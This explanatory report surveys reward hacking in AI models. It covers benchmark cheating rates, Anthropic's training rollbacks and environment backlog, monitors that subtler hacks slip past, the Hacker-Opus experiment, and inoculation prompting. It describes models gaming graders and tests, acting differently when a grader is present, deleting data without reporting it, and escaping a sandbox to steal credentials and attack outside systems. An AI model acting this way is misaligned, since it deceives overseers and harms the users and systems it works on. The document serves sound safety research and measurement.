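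The training of Mythos Preview also shows why a lower rate of reward hacking in a finished model isn't evidence that there was none during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of the model's reinforcement learning in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

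Anthropic returned to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the training tasks before continuing. Both steps mattered. A rollback alone might only have delayed the habits, because the same rewards could have taught them to the model again. And if Anthropic had changed the tasks without rolling back, the model might have kept its knowledge of the exploits, as Beigi and colleagues' model apparently did while it trained on complete tests.

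OpenAI's record is harder to follow. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol hampered METR's attempt to measure the model's abilities in 2026. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and computer tasks. Those actions include getting around controls, making unauthorised purchases and losing data, so the improvement doesn't measure reward hacking alone.

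Results from outside tests are also uneven. MIRI cites a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on roughly 80% of early tasks from MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models on cybersecurity tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran those tests and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

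AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. It attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model, including alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. This is evidence that more capable models don't always cheat more. It is weaker evidence about the effect of more reinforcement learning, since capability also depends on a model's size and its earlier training.

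### Low and high rates on the same test

In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security and safety testing company, launched the public Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test therefore covers careless or harmful ways of reaching a goal as well as tampering with a score.

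The results range widely, as Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps near the top of the ranking may mean little, because the order of the leading models could depend on a handful of runs. If each of the 25 scenarios had a single variant, every model would have had 125 runs, and one run would be 0.8% of the total. The scoring is probably more complicated than that, since rates such as 4.1% aren't multiples of 0.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by a handful of runs.

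The models with the lowest rates of reward hacking are among the most capable, and they come from companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Training a leading model therefore doesn't have to produce a high rate. The test doesn't show how each company achieved its result. A developer could get the same low rate by preventing exploits during training, rolling them back, or training the finished model to stop using them.

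Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent with a rate of 4.1% is more likely than not to have cheated after 17 opportunities, and an agent with a rate of 0.8% after 87.

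CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced much higher rates. Its researchers planted bait, such as a file with a finished solution, in ten kinds of task and didn't expressly forbid the models from using it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Rates also varied widely by kind of task. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks.

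By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best CheatBench result, at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The next-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, was at 39%. On Gray Swan's test, however, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. Newer versions of OpenAI's models may explain some of the difference. Different bait may explain some too, because a model can reliably follow explicit rules and still copy a solution that nobody told it to leave alone. Neither ranking measures how often models hack rewards in general.

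### Loopholes that appear faster than repairs

Anthropic's account of its own training is the main evidence that low rates of reward hacking don't prove developers have the problem under control. The company trains its models through thousands of attempts at tasks. Each task's files, tools and checker make up its environment. Late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic found that the model tended to hack, and it then built tools to catch the behaviour. These began as a handful of classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

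By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Every flagged environment needed a human decision, and the company says reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process and required each repaired environment to pass it before returning to training.

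The new checks flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix. That share includes broken tasks and faulty settings as well as reward hacks, so it isn't a rate of hacking. The automated review missed some problems, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

A backlog like this can grow even if every repair is permanent. Suppose a company adds 1,000 environments a month, 100 of them have loopholes, and its staff can repair 60. The backlog then grows by 40 a month. If the company added only 500, with 50 loopholes, the backlog would shrink by 10 a month. In this example, the failure comes from adding environments too quickly, not from training too long on any one reward, so slowing down or adding staff would fix it.

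Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research nonprofit Palisade Research, compares stopping reward hacking to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers fix one trick and a more sophisticated one appears. Extra reviewers might not solve this problem. Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026) takes his comparison from an article in MIT Technology Review. His view is close to claim 3, but he adds that the new tricks get harder to catch.

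In controlled experiments with patches and detectors, blocking one exploit often led models to another, which supports the first part. Anthropic's backlog shows that new loopholes can appear faster than repairs, but it doesn't show that repairs caused the new ones or made them more sophisticated. Anthropic later wrote that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance, which is closer to Ladish's view.

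METR explains how a countermeasure might produce more sophisticated cheating. If developers penalise the hacks that a monitor catches, subtler hacks that it misses still earn full reward, so training favours them. METR recommends using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring code, so that the exploits earn no reward even when undetected. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its high-risk training environments in summer 2026, it likewise adapted the design to avoid rewarding evasion.

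A decline in the published rates of reward hacking would be hard to interpret, because a test that counts only recognisable cheating would record the same improvement whether a model had become honest or had learned to hide its methods. METR warned in 2025 that, if blatant reward hacking disappeared, researchers would have to look more carefully before concluding that developers had solved the problem. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that training may already be teaching some models to avoid monitors.

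Exploits can also pass from one model to its successors. MIRI describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to responses mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained against it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those models' responses, which passed on the habit. Repairing the reward model would not have removed these examples from the training data. Khalifa and colleagues found a more harmful version of this effect in experiments where a small share of cheating examples made some models far more likely to hack later.

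### A model trained on known loopholes

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without these protections. They trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's own environments. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in the rest.

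Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training tasks and then went much further in simulated cybersecurity tests. It broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain it, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The same model before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Anthropic's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the simulations.

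The misbehaviour depended heavily on the situation. Hacker-Opus pursued high scores when a grader was present, but otherwise appeared to behave well. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls impossible tasks the classic trigger, with hacking rising from 37% to 97%. He also notes that the model's overall grade on an automated alignment test improved slightly after the training that taught it to cheat, so a developer relying on that grade would have missed the change.

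Ordinary models may also respond to signs of a grader. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reason about what their grader will reward, even when not prompted to. This reasoning makes results from an obvious test a less reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove cheating.

Qi and colleagues consider Hacker-Opus a plausible stand-in for a model Anthropic might have produced without its efforts to prevent hacking. The comparison probably overstates the effect of those efforts. Every environment in the experiment had a known loophole, whereas Anthropic flagged little more than a tenth of the environments in its normal mix, and only some of those for reward hacking. In a mixed run, honest work on tasks without loopholes might have kept the exploits from becoming so dominant.

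The experiment is still good evidence that the choice of environments can greatly change what a model learns. It doesn't support the idea that countermeasures leave the end state unchanged, but it also doesn't show that they prevent hacking permanently. The researchers compared finished models and didn't test whether a protected model would eventually reach the same state in a longer run. Commenting on the results, one of the researchers calls reward hacking "really hard to get rid of" in very large amounts of reinforcement learning, and expects this to get harder as models get smarter.

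### Making reward hacking less harmful

The same researcher recommends a technique called inoculation prompting for hacks that developers fail to prevent. Anthropic had tested it in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers took a model that had finished its initial training on text, gave it information about ways to exploit tests, and trained it on real programming environments that were vulnerable to those exploits. They mostly kept problems that the model found hard to solve honestly, because this made it learn to hack sooner.

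Learning to hack also led the model to deceive people and sabotage work on other tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI later followed up the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They did their training outside Anthropic's production environments and released their code.

Anthropic's researchers then varied the instructions about cheating in the model's training prompts. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that prompts permitting the exploits reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against them increased it.

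A likely explanation is that the prompt changes what the reinforced behaviour has in common with other behaviour. Inoculation prompting works in four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model that exploiting the checker is acceptable in this setting.
2. The model finds an exploit and receives the usual reward.
3. Training makes the exploit more probable, but as something the instructions allowed.
4. Developers leave the permission out when people use the finished model.

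If the prompt forbids cheating but the exploit still earns a reward, the third step instead reinforces breaking an instruction to get a high score. A model can apply that lesson to many tasks unrelated to the original loophole.

This procedure does not reduce the reward for the exploit. It could make reward hacking more common during training, because a model with permission may try the exploit more often from the start. In the two-behaviour example with β = 0.2, raising the exploit's starting share from 0.01% to 1% would raise its final share from 1.5% to 60%. This is because the KL penalty would then measure drift from a model that already used the exploit fairly often.

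Unlike countermeasures that delay or prevent hacking, inoculation prompting therefore changes what else a model learns when it cheats. A developer could use it to reduce deception and sabotage while the rate of reward hacking in training stayed the same or rose, so better results on tests of those behaviours would not show that the model had stopped exploiting its checker. Hacking would also still impair training on the task itself, because each rewarded exploit takes the place of a genuine solution that training could have reinforced.
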